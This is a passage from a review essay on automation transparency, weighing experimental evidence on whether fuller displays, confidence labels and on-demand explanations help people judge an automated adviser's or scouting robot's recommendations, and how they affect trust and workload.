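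In the first experiment, 73 students saw each mission for six seconds without the advice and rated its difficulty from 1 to 10. They then either picked a display or confirmed the one the experimenters had assigned, and had up to 24 seconds to choose a vehicle. The screen labelled each mission as low or high risk. Mistakes reduced a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, with larger deductions on high-risk missions.

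The fuller display did not significantly affect accuracy, although it had in the laboratory's earlier work. The researchers therefore made the second experiment, with 88 new students, more like the earlier ones. They removed the preview, the difficulty ratings and the risk labels, and put the two fixed displays in separate blocks of missions instead of mixing them. In the choice block, the brief display appeared by default, and people could open the fuller one at any time.

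| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which people chose the fuller display | 39% | 43% |
| People who never chose it | 12 of 73 | 21 of 88 |
| People who chose it every time | 4 of 73 | 12 of 88 |
| Workload with a choice | Higher than with the fixed displays | No significant difference |
| Trust with a choice | No significant difference | Higher than with the fixed brief display |

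Across both experiments, people chose the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions. They seemed to use it when they thought they needed it. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of the missions where they chose it at 5.5 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others, a large difference (d = 1.03). In the second, 63 per cent of those who opened it at least once said they had based their choice on difficulty.

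Risk did not significantly affect which display people chose. They chose the fuller one on 40 per cent of high-risk missions and 37 per cent of low-risk ones (p = 0.10). This may be because they didn't care enough about the bonus, but the researchers doubt it, since the same payment scheme had led people to check advice more carefully in an earlier experiment.

Having a choice did not improve accuracy. Sensitivity, which measures how well people told good advice from bad, did not differ significantly between the three displays in either experiment (F < 1 in the first, p = 0.07 in the second). In the first experiment, people accepted good advice slightly more often with the fuller display, whether fixed or chosen, but were no better at rejecting bad advice.

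People accepted 88 per cent of good advice with the fixed brief display and 92 per cent with the fixed fuller one. When they could choose, they opened the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions and accepted 91 per cent of good advice. If they had picked those missions at random, they should have accepted about 89.6 per cent. Rounding and chance could easily account for the difference, so there is little sign that people picked the missions where the fuller display would help most.

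### Six experiments together

If a fuller display doesn't help when it is always shown, it is unlikely to help more when people have to ask for it. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore combined the results of six experiments from their laboratory, including these two, to see whether the fuller display generally helps when it is always shown. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments and gives more weight to more precise results.

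On average, people with the fixed fuller display used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster and reported less workload than people with the fixed brief one. They also trusted the adviser more and found it more usable. They were more accurate because they accepted more good advice, but they did not reject significantly more bad advice. The comparisons of workload, trust and usability leave out the first of the two new experiments, because its questionnaires came after a block that mixed both fixed displays.

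The second experiment agrees with the earlier ones better than its p-value suggests. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity between the two fixed displays excluded zero. In the last of the three blocks, people using the fuller fixed display had significantly higher sensitivity than those using the other one (p = 0.03), but there was no difference in the first block. People may need practice before they can use the extra information well.

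The first experiment fits less well. The researchers suspect that the preview weakened the benefit of the fuller display, or that switching displays between missions kept people from developing a way to read the charts. If switching was the problem, it would also count against letting people choose, because someone who opens the charts on two missions in five gets less practice with them than someone who sees them every time.

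The combined results therefore weaken the case for letting people choose how much to see. If always showing more information usually improves decisions, people who leave the fuller display closed on 59 per cent of missions lose that benefit on those missions, unless they would have decided correctly anyway.

### Knowing when to ask

People have to notice that they need help before they can ask for it, and advice can be wrong even when a mission seems easy. Participants found a mission hard when, for example, two of the three factors had equal weight, or when rain and other conditions affected several factors. But suppose travel time counts for 80 per cent of the decision and the adviser has overlooked rain on the faster vehicle's route. The mission looks easy and the brief display doesn't show the mistake, so the person has no particular reason to open the charts.

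The soldier has the same problem. He will ask why the robot suddenly turned into a gully, but he has no cue to ask anything when it misses soft ground on the planned route and keeps going. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, perhaps based on how well they have done without help. That could correct overconfidence, but it wouldn't reveal an adviser's mistake on an easy mission.

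People also avoid effort. In a pilot study, participants were more reluctant to choose the fuller display than the researchers had expected, so the main experiments added no clutter or loading time to it. Participants in those experiments still left it closed on most missions. On a small screen with a slow radio link, a soldier would probably open it less often.

This reluctance contrasts with what people say they want. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), a study of software users, notes that people tend to accept an offered explanation because it seems to have no downside. A designer who only asks soldiers whether they want a button for more detail will therefore probably overestimate how often they would press it.

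Choosing also takes effort. Workload ratings in the first experiment were higher after the choice block, even though it was half as long as the block with fixed displays. Participants had to confirm their display in both blocks, so the extra effort probably came from deciding, not from pressing the button. In the second experiment, where people could ignore the button, choice did not significantly raise workload. The researchers think this may be because the two experiments measured workload differently, but a brief display that needs no decision may also be less tiring than a question before every mission.

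In the second experiment, 33 of the 88 participants either never opened the fuller display or opened it every time, so in practice they had a fixed display.

Training might help people choose better. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, had participants judge the movements of ships with a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Once they could choose, they did less of both, but still performed better than they had without the aid.

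A request button encourages careful thought only in people who decide to press it, but a design can also make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance on an AI adviser more than showing explanations did, although there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it.

### Choosing how much the machine does

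Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, found that people did better with an assigned level of automation than with one they chose. Participants had to pick out lines and tones that lasted less time than the others, with help from a machine that was right 90 per cent of the time. In one experiment, 36 students could switch between four levels, from doing everything themselves to letting the machine decide unless they vetoed its answer. In another, 32 students had a fixed level. Half had the veto level, and the other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the machine's.

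Sensitivity (d′) averaged 2.27 for students with the veto arrangement, 1.77 for those who answered first, and about 1.65 for those who could choose. The researchers offer three possible reasons for the last result: switching levels took attention, people didn't recognise when they needed more help, and some preferred a way of working that wasn't the most effective.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Thropp and colleagues compared different people in separate experiments and did not test the difference statistically. Only the average for students with a choice includes answers they gave before seeing the machine's, which probably exaggerates the gap.

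The result applies only partly to choosing information, because these students were choosing who made the decision. A machine that correctly identifies about 90 per cent of both the short and the long signals has a sensitivity of about 2.56 alone, higher than any of the three averages, so students who kept more decisions for themselves were taking them from a machine that was better at the task. A soldier who leaves a display closed still has the same decision to make, but with less information. The researchers' three reasons could still apply to that soldier, and so could their warning that the control people want "does not necessarily reflect their actual needs".

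### Equal accuracy with less on the screen

The best defence of letting people choose how much to see is that it can be useful without improving accuracy. If people decide as well with the fuller information open on 43 per cent of missions as they do with it always open, choice saves them a lot of reading, and a soldier could spend that time watching the treeline.

The results of Tatasciore and colleagues are compatible with this reply but don't establish it. In the second experiment, choice and the fixed fuller display did not differ significantly in sensitivity, decision time, workload, trust or usability. But a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equally good, and people accepted good advice slightly more often with the fixed fuller display, though this just missed significance (p = 0.053). People also made correct decisions faster with the fixed fuller display than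 with the fixed brief one, whereas having a choice was not significantly faster than either.

The same reasoning would favour the fixed brief display. Its sensitivity did not differ significantly from the others in these two experiments, and it put even less on the screen. To justify offering a choice instead, a designer needs evidence that the fuller display helps on the missions where people open it. The experiments can't provide that, because people opened it on the missions they found harder, where they would probably have made more mistakes anyway.

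Any saving would matter most to people with other tasks to do, and these participants had only the vehicle task. Vogl and colleagues tested 24 US Army aviators on four simulated cockpit tasks at once and recommend giving pilots explanations on demand, because a permanently transparent display increased their workload. But the pilots could not open or close the display in any condition. They could only choose whether to let the automation take over a task. They understood the situation better when they had this choice than when the automation took over without their approval, and they spent less time checking the tasks it was handling.

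There is better evidence that people like having a choice. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann ran online studies with 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers, some of whom could switch between automation that helped with information and automation that helped with decisions. Those who could switch rarely did, but having the option could make them feel more autonomous and led to high satisfaction. It did not harm performance or add workload.

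A designer could keep that benefit but show the fuller display by default and let the person close it. The 21 people who never pressed the button in the second experiment would then have seen the display that has usually led to better decisions in this task. Tatasciore and colleagues did not test that version. It would suit the soldier only if closing the display took less attention than ignoring it.

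## Does more information improve judgment of the robot, or only raise agreement with it?

Tatasciore and colleagues combined their laboratory's six experiments and found that a fuller display led people to accept more good advice but not to reject significantly more bad advice. Perhaps the display only made the adviser more convincing. If an adviser is usually right, people who agree with it more often will make more correct decisions, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

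To separate better judgment from greater agreement, researchers use signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people pick out a signal from noise. It sorts decisions about a recommendation into four kinds:

| | The person accepts | The person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is right | Hit | Miss |
| The recommendation is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A false alarm here means accepting wrong advice, even though no alarm sounds. The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong ones that the person accepts. Two measures combine these rates:

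d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent.

Signal detection theory assumes that a person accepts a recommendation when it makes a strong enough impression. Right recommendations tend to make stronger impressions than wrong ones, but not always. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias, c, reflects how strong an impression the person requires, and it is negative for someone who leans towards agreeing. An informative display should raise d′, while one that was only persuasive would lower c without changing d′.

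### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a robot gives the right advice on 75 of 100 missions, and a person completes all 100 twice, once with a brief display and once with a fuller one.

| Display | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 60 | 14 | 74 | 0.99 | −0.35 |
| Fuller | 69 | 14 | 83 | 1.56 | −0.63 |

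With the fuller display, this person makes nine more correct decisions, all by accepting correct recommendations. They still accept 11 wrong recommendations, the same number as with the other display. They are better at telling good advice from bad, and also more inclined to agree with the robot.

The person's d′ rises even though they catch no more mistakes, because accepting more right recommendations without accepting more wrong ones takes better judgment. If a display only made them agree more often, d′ would stay at 0.99, and by the time they accepted 69 right recommendations they would also accept 16 or 17 wrong ones instead of 11.

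The merely persuasive display would also raise the number of correct decisions, from 74 to 77 or 78, and accepting everything without looking would raise it to 75. An experimenter who reported only accuracy could mistake any of these gains for better judgment.

Leaning towards agreement can be reasonable. When three recommendations in four are right and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the value of c that gives the most correct decisions is ln(25/75)/d′. For a d′ of 1.56 that is about −0.71, so the person in the example, at −0.63, agrees slightly too seldom. If accepting a wrong recommendation is three times as serious as rejecting a right one, the best value is zero, and the same person agrees far too readily. A soldier whose robot might drive into a minefield is probably closer to the second situation.

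### Better judgment, but no more errors caught

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found much the same pattern as the example. They gave 131 students the laboratory's vehicle task with an adviser that was right 75 per cent of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with the brief display and 100 with the fuller one, and learned after each one whether the adviser had been right. Both displays stayed on the screen while people decided, so the experiment varied the amount of information but not its timing.

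| | Brief display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

Every difference in the table is significant except the one in how much wrong advice people rejected. Over 100 missions, people accepted about four more right recommendations with the fuller display, but they accepted about seven wrong recommendations whichever display they had.

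The fuller display therefore did more than raise agreement. If people had reached a 91 per cent hit rate only by agreeing more often, their correct rejections should have fallen from 72 to about 63 per cent. Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that more transparency may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. They base this on the change in c, although people did not accept more wrong advice with the fuller display. By the formula above, people would have made slightly more correct decisions with either display if they had been more inclined to agree, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

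Despite this gain, supervisors are no better protected against the adviser's mistakes. The design of the charts may explain why. On each factor, a green border marked the vehicle that the adviser rated better, so a mistake could put the border around the wrong vehicle. Wrong calculations looked as tidy as right ones, and students could catch them only by comparing the charts with the map. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't record where people looked.

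It would fit the more favourable results, though. Mercado and colleagues' fuller displays and RoboLeader's short reason both helped people reject bad advice, and in both experiments people had accurate information that counted against that advice.

The rise in trust is also hard to describe as calibration, because the adviser was equally reliable with both displays. People may have trusted it more because they could use it better, or because the charts made it look competent.

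### Conflicting results on wrong advice

Other experiments had mixed results on how a fuller display affects correct rejections. The least favourable result comes from *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, 2021). According to Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency in that experiment increased automation bias, lowered correct rejections and reduced d′. The fall in d′ is the most troubling of these effects because it means that people judged the advice less well, in addition to agreeing with it more often.

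In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants chose vehicles with help from an imperfect adviser, and could check its advice with a calculator for a small penalty. People with the more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved effort. That seems fair when the display contains what the calculator would have shown. But if the display repeats the adviser's mistake, a person who reads it instead of using the calculator loses an independent check.

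Loft and colleagues found that people checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice when more money was at stake, but not when the display showed more information.

*The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) describes a study in which 32 participants worked with a swarm, a large group of simple robots that coordinate among themselves. The study distinguished trust based on the swarm's reliability from trust based on its transparency. Both were associated with more reliance on the swarm and faster responses. But participants with more reliability-based trust rejected wrong advice less often, while those with more transparency-based trust rejected it more often.

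If this holds generally, why someone trusts the robot matters as much as how much they trust it. A soldier who trusts the scouting robot because it has been right all week may stop checking. One who trusts it because the reasons it gives have held up has presumably been reading them, and is better placed to notice a bad one.

However, these are correlations. People who were good at catching mistakes may have found the transparent display more useful and so trusted it more. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes the finding as though transparency-based trust had increased correct rejections, which is a stronger claim than the original paper's abstract makes.

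Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, describe what seems to be the same swarm experiment, with advice that was right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Transparency improved people's use of the advice about equally at both levels of reliability. They also mention a study of a simulated squad robot that was right 67 or 100 per cent of the time. The only effect in that study was that people trusted the more reliable robot more.

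### When the adviser is more or less reliable

Gegoff and colleagues varied the adviser's reliability in an experiment with 193 participants, using the vehicle task. The adviser's information and recommendation were both right on either 65 or 90 per cent of 120 missions. Everyone saw the adviser's final scores for each vehicle, and half also saw how it had calculated them. No one was given a brief display, so the experiment compared a detailed display with a more detailed one.

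When people saw only the final scores, those working with the unreliable adviser had a lower hit rate than those working with the reliable one, but the hit rates did not differ significantly when people also saw the calculations. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the fullest display prevented disuse because people could judge each recommendation by its contents instead of by the adviser's record.

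Their definition of a hit makes that harder to interpret. To score one, a participant had to accept a right recommendation and correctly say whether the information behind it was accurate. Someone who accepted the right vehicle but misjudged the information did not score a hit, even though they had taken good advice. The fullest display may therefore have helped people understand the adviser's calculations more than it changed which advice they accepted.

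Neither the display nor the adviser's reliability had a significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. But among people with the fullest display, those with the unreliable adviser rejected 76 per cent of wrong recommendations, while those with the reliable adviser rejected 65 per cent. People with the reliable adviser and the less detailed display rejected 67 per cent, so the extra detail did not help people catch the mistakes of an adviser that was nearly always right.

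Gegoff and colleagues think that people checked less carefully when the adviser had a good record. That is plausible, and a soldier with a reliable robot would probably do the same. A display has to be useful in this situation, since reliable robots are the ones armies will want to use. But the evidence is thin, because the reliable adviser made errors on only about 12 of the 120 missions, and not all of those errors led to a wrong recommendation.

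Participants trusted the reliable adviser more (an average of 3.14 out of 5) than the less reliable one (2.30), and the amount of information displayed made no significant difference to their trust. Their trust seems well calibrated, but the experimenters had told them beforehand roughly how reliable their adviser was and gave them feedback after every mission.

### The same information without a recommendation

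If extra information improves people's own judgment, it should also help when the system makes no recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students. One group had no extra information, another saw the system's final scores for each vehicle, and the third saw both the scores and the calculations. Everyone completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5 per cent of the time, and 60 without one.

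The researchers expected the information to help more without a recommendation, because people who had to decide for themselves would study it more closely. People did seem to do this. After each mission, they judged whether the information had been accurate, and they were right 94 per cent of the time without a recommendation and 93 per cent with one, a tiny but statistically significant difference.

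Their choices, however, were better only when the extra information came with a recommendation. People who had both chose the right vehicle on 91 per cent of missions, significantly more often than people who had no extra information. Those who had the information but no recommendation were right on 86 per cent, no better than people without the information.

When people had the extra information alongside a recommendation, d′ rose, which means they told good recommendations from bad ones more accurately. They also leaned further towards agreeing, as in the 2024 experiment. Better choices alone would not show improved judgment, because the recommendations were usually right, so people who simply trusted them more would also choose better.

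Another explanation is that a recommendation gives people a claim to test. Someone who knows that the system favours the blue vehicle can look for the reason in the charts and see whether it holds. Without a recommendation, they have to compare two vehicles on three factors, and the charts may save them little effort.

There may be no real difference for either explanation to account for. The information helped significantly when it came with a recommendation and not when it came without one, but the difference between those two effects was not significant (p = 0.28). The planned comparisons support showing the information with a recommendation, but they don't establish that it is useless without one.

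Participants still got some advice from the charts on missions without a recommendation. The charts contained the same errors in both halves of the experiment, so they favoured the wrong vehicle on 17.5 per cent of missions, whether or not the system recommended it. Similarly, a scouting robot that marks a ditch on the planned route and open ground beside it has more or less recommended a detour without proposing one.

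### How sure the robot is

Stating the adviser's confidence might help people catch the mistakes that charts hide. A label such as "somewhat confident" shows people where to check more carefully, though not what is wrong.

Half the students in the 2024 experiment saw confidence labels. The adviser was right 90 per cent of the time when labelled "highly confident" and 60 per cent of the time when labelled "somewhat confident". Tatasciore and colleagues explained both figures beforehand, and each label appeared on half the missions.

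| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

Students clearly used the confidence labels, agreeing more readily with highly confident advice and taking longer over the rest. But d′, which measures how well they told good advice from bad, did not differ significantly between the labels, so the labels changed how readily students accepted advice without improving their judgment of it. The gains and losses cancelled out, and students with labels did no better overall than students without them. They also trusted the adviser no more.

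The "somewhat confident" label did not send people to the fuller display at the right moments, although the researchers had hoped it would. On missions with that label, people rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice with the brief display and 75 per cent with the fuller one.

Giving people more information had a better result in an earlier experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots using a decision aid to handle in-flight icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a display of its current confidence, updated for each case. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the pilots who saw its confidence were less prone to automation bias.

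The results probably differ because low confidence meant different things in the two tasks. The pilots' aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, which some said they did. In the vehicle task, "somewhat confident" advice was still more likely to be right than wrong. The table shows what the same rule would achieve in each case, assuming 100 choices between two options, with high confidence in half of them.

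| | Accept everything | Reject all low-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as in the icing study (89% and 25%) | 57 correct | 82 correct |
| Accuracy as in the vehicle task (90% and 60%) | 75 correct | 65 correct |

The pilots could respond to low confidence by doing the opposite of what the aid advised, while the students could only check for a mistake and had to find it themselves. The pilots' rule also led them to reject the aid's advice when it was unsure but right.

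For the scouting robot, a confidence display is therefore likely to help most if the robot can detect conditions in which it is usually wrong. If it can report only that it is slightly less reliable in woodland, the soldier has much less to act on. The icing study compared current confidence with a fixed overall figure, so it doesn't show that a constant display is better than an occasional warning.

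Other studies of graded confidence have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged whether a picture had more blue or orange dots. Showing them an aid's certainty did not help, whether as a rating, odds or a percentage. Graded alarms, which have a middle level such as "potentially too high", did improve performance compared with simple alarms. People in the alarm studies were doing another task at the same time, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that someone with less time to check may depend more on a confidence signal. The soldier watching a treeline has less time to check than the students in the 2024 experiment did.

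### A ship that explained its rules in advance

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two other kinds of information with Caskade, an aid for avoiding collisions at sea. Students steered a simulated ship while another approached, and Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The rules of navigation normally favour turning right and passing behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better.

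In one experiment, 28 of the 56 participants saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage with each recommendation. The percentage made no significant difference to how often participants followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted Caskade. Those who saw it accepted 61 per cent of wrong recommendations and the others accepted 51 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

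The percentages were not very informative because they stayed within a narrow range while Caskade's real accuracy varied widely. The last column averages across people who saw the percentages and people who didn't.

| Difficulty | Confidence shown | Turns Caskade got right | Turns people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

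A participant who believed the figures would have doubted Caskade on the easy problems, where it never made a mistake, and trusted it too much on the hard ones. Participants still accepted less advice on harder problems, perhaps because they had learned from the feedback where Caskade tended to fail. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely more on the aid when a problem was too hard for them.

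The other experiment, with 72 students, tested an explanation given before the task. An earlier version of Caskade did not account for the rules of navigation, and people often refused its left turns. The new version accounted for the rules, and the instructions explained this. Participants therefore knew that when it recommended a left turn, there was a reason to depart from the rules.

People accepted 61 per cent of correct left turns, compared with 48 per cent in the earlier study, and 68 per cent of wrong recommendations, down from 85, which on paper is the ideal result. The training also took up none of the participants' attention during the task, which supports Lyons's suggestion that training can supply some of the information a display would otherwise have to show.

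But the comparison is with different people in an older study, and Caskade's calculations had changed along with the explanation, so either change could have made the difference. Each person also saw only four wrong recommendations. People followed Caskade more sensibly than those in the older study but could barely tell when it was wrong. They accepted 68 per cent of wrong turns and 72 per cent of correct ones, a d′ of only about 0.1. The paper is also inconsistent about safety, reporting an improvement over the earlier study in one place and no difference in another.

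### What would settle the question

In most of these studies, people accepted more right advice when they saw more of the reasoning behind it. In the vehicle experiments that used d′, they were usually also better at telling right advice from wrong, so it is too strong to say that information only raises agreement. It is still unclear whether information helps people stop a robot that is about to do the wrong thing. A single accuracy score can't show this, and even d′ can rise when people catch no more mistakes. Experimenters need to report correct rejections separately, along with hits and bias.

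Experiments also need enough wrong actions to measure how often people reject them, which is harder the better the robot is. If someone would reject 70 per cent of wrong actions in the long run, their score over 25 of them will typically be about nine percentage points too high or too low. Realistic experiments therefore need many decisions, because a robot that is right 95 per cent of the time would have to make 500 to produce 25 wrong ones.

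The robot's reliability has to vary as well, preferably within the same mission. It could be right 95 per cent of the time on open ground and 60 per cent in woodland, with an equally detailed display in both. If the display improves judgment, people should reject more wrong detours in both places without rejecting more right ones. If it only persuades, they will accept more detours, right and wrong, and this will do the most harm in woodland, where the robot is wrong more often.

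Some of the wrong detours should contain a mistake that the partner can detect, such as a ditch that appears on the robot's map but not in its camera image. In others, everything the robot shows should contain the same mistake. More information could then increase correct rejections only for the detours that people can check, and a single average would hide this difference.

The robot should also carry on unless its partner stops it. The students had to press a button to accept a recommendation, but a soldier accepts a detour by doing nothing, so a moment's inattention counts as agreement.

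## Does more information add to the human's workload?

If the scouting robot carries on unless the soldier stops it, the soldier needs spare attention to catch a wrong detour. Extra information uses some of that attention, but it can also save the soldier from working out what the robot is doing.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites evidence from Ku and colleagues (2025) that when people's workload is high, their trust is a weaker predictor of how much they depend on automation. A display that calibrated the soldier's trust but kept them too busy might therefore do little to improve their decisions.

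*Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, a review, gives overlong explanations and complicated animations as examples of information that adds to workload. In its example of information that reduces workload, a robot reports the cause of an abnormal condition on the road, so people don't have to guess.

Displaying the information people need can also leave them with less to keep in mind, as Van de Merwe and colleagues point out. A soldier whose screen shows the robot's destination, battery level and arrival time doesn't have to remember them while scanning for movement.

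The saving in workload is probably greatest when the robot does something surprising. According to *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, workload rises suddenly when something unexpected happens and the operator can't understand what the automation is doing.

Messages from the robot can save the soldier time or take up more of it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the robot turns off its route, and the soldier would need 20 seconds with the map to work out why. Reading the reason takes four seconds, so one message at the turn saves 16. If the robot also sends 30 routine messages that take two seconds each, a soldier who reads them all spends 44 more seconds than with no messages.

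In the vehicle experiment where the adviser was right 65 or 90 per cent of the time, Gegoff and colleagues found that people who saw how the adviser had calculated its scores rated their workload at 53.0 on average, compared with 57.6 for those who saw only the final scores. They also made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds instead of 18.0. Everyone had to judge whether the adviser's information was accurate, so people without the calculations probably had to do more of the arithmetic themselves. A soldier who wasn't going to check the robot's arithmetic would benefit less from seeing it. Tatasciore and colleagues also found lower workload with the fuller display in their 2024 experiment.

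### What 17 studies found

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues is the broadest summary of the evidence on workload. They searched three databases, screened 1,575 papers, read 59 in full and kept 17. Only two of the 17 found that more information raised workload. The others that reported on workload found no change or a reduction.

Neither of the two exceptions is strong evidence of overload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the simulated squad robot's display when it included the robot's motives, predictions and uncertainty. That shows they spent longer taking in the information, as a designer would expect if they were using it.

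In the other study, people supervised a simple robot and put it back on course whenever it left its track. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings rose with more information, mainly on the scale for physical demand. The experimenters thought people had counted the extra reading as physical work. That may be right, but higher ratings of physical demand are weak evidence of greater mental effort.

Van de Merwe and colleagues also sorted the studies by what the person had to do.

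| Person's role | Studies | Effect of more information on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the system's proposals | 6 | No change found |
| Supervising, and stepping in when necessary | 5 | Mostly lower, but higher with the simple robot |
| Only monitoring | 6 | Mixed: longer looks at the squad robot's display, lower workload with an automated wingman, otherwise no clear effect |

The soldier is most like the supervisors, for whom the results were mostly favourable. In one of the supervisory tasks, an unmanned aircraft could send a message such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". People who received information about the aircraft's capabilities reported lower workload. Such a message gives the supervisor a short list of things to do, so it may save more effort than a description of the aircraft's internal state.

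The wingman result may have a different cause. The automated aircraft told its human partner that it intended to help and to correct the partner's mistakes. People may have felt less burdened because they expected help, regardless of what they learned about how the aircraft worked.

Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution because some of the studies they reviewed were small; samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. A small study can easily miss a real rise in workload. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experimenter would miss a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) about two times in three. Several findings of "no change" are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, especially since the reviewers could only count results, not pool them, because some papers reported too few statistics.

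Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the task. Only four used people the reviewers counted as experts, and in two of those they were car drivers. All 17 compared less information with more, so they are poor evidence on whether a constant stream is more tiring than an occasional message.

### Nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), one of the few studies with professional operators, found that the benefit of transparency depended on what the automation did. Its three experiments used licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

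The first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, interlocks (which block unsafe actions) and automatic protection systems. The more transparent version showed automatic activity next to the relevant component on the operators' normal displays, gave spoken and written reports, and had separate displays for examining controllers and programs in detail. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators using this version found the task less complex, responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and completed more of their goals.

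Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken reports covered what had failed and why. The feedback in the first experiment covered only what had failed.

In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out procedures across the whole plant during a cold start-up. Operators with the less transparent version had to infer the agent's progress from readings such as temperatures and pressures. The others also had dedicated displays of the agent's current step, planned actions, history and alerts. Workload and situation awareness did not differ between the two groups, even though the displays should have saved operators a lot of inference. Operators with the displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often.

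Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. If so, a soldier with a detailed robot display might similarly follow the robot's plan closely and miss the person behind the wall.

Another possibility is that information about an agent is less useful than information about a valve, wherever it is displayed. The experiments can't separate these explanations because both the kind of automation and the design of the displays changed. An experiment could put the agent's current step next to the equipment it was operating. If operators then noticed as many deviations as they did without the agent displays, the separate screens would be the likely cause. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude more cautiously that designers shouldn't assume the benefits of displaying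 information about components extend to agents.

### Navigators who took longer to understand

A system can take longer to understand without feeling harder to use. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and grounding. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four displays gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

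Displays with more information improved situation awareness without increasing workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand its decisions and plans.

The finding on workload is more convincing than many null results because the measure did detect an increase in the navigators' workload in complex traffic. It could still have missed a smaller effect from the display.

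Complex traffic normally made the navigators' situation awareness worse, but with more transparency they understood the system's reasoning well even then. This suggests that the fuller display helped them most when they would otherwise have had the most to work out.

Whether the extra time is acceptable depends on how soon the person has to act. A ship's navigator may have several minutes before two vessels come close, while the soldier may have only a few seconds before the robot enters the gully. The researchers warn developers to be careful in time-critical uses. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, which did put people under time pressure, four short spoken updates caused no measurable rise in workload.

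### Pilots with an extra panel

Vogl and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory recommended giving pilots explanations on demand. They based this advice on a rise in workload, but their published averages are poor evidence of that rise.

The four cockpit tasks were responding to warning lights, tuning radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. Automation could take over any of them and performed each at a set level of about 80 to 85 per cent. Each of the 24 aviators completed four ten-minute sessions, two with an extra panel and two without. The order varied between aviators, so practice shouldn't have favoured either display.

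The panel showed an estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which the system would offer or impose help. In Lyons's terms, much of this was robot-of-human information, about how the system assessed the pilot, unlike a robot's reason for leaving a road. The panel also gave the pilot controls to adjust how the system decided to offer or impose help, so any added workload might not have come from the information alone.

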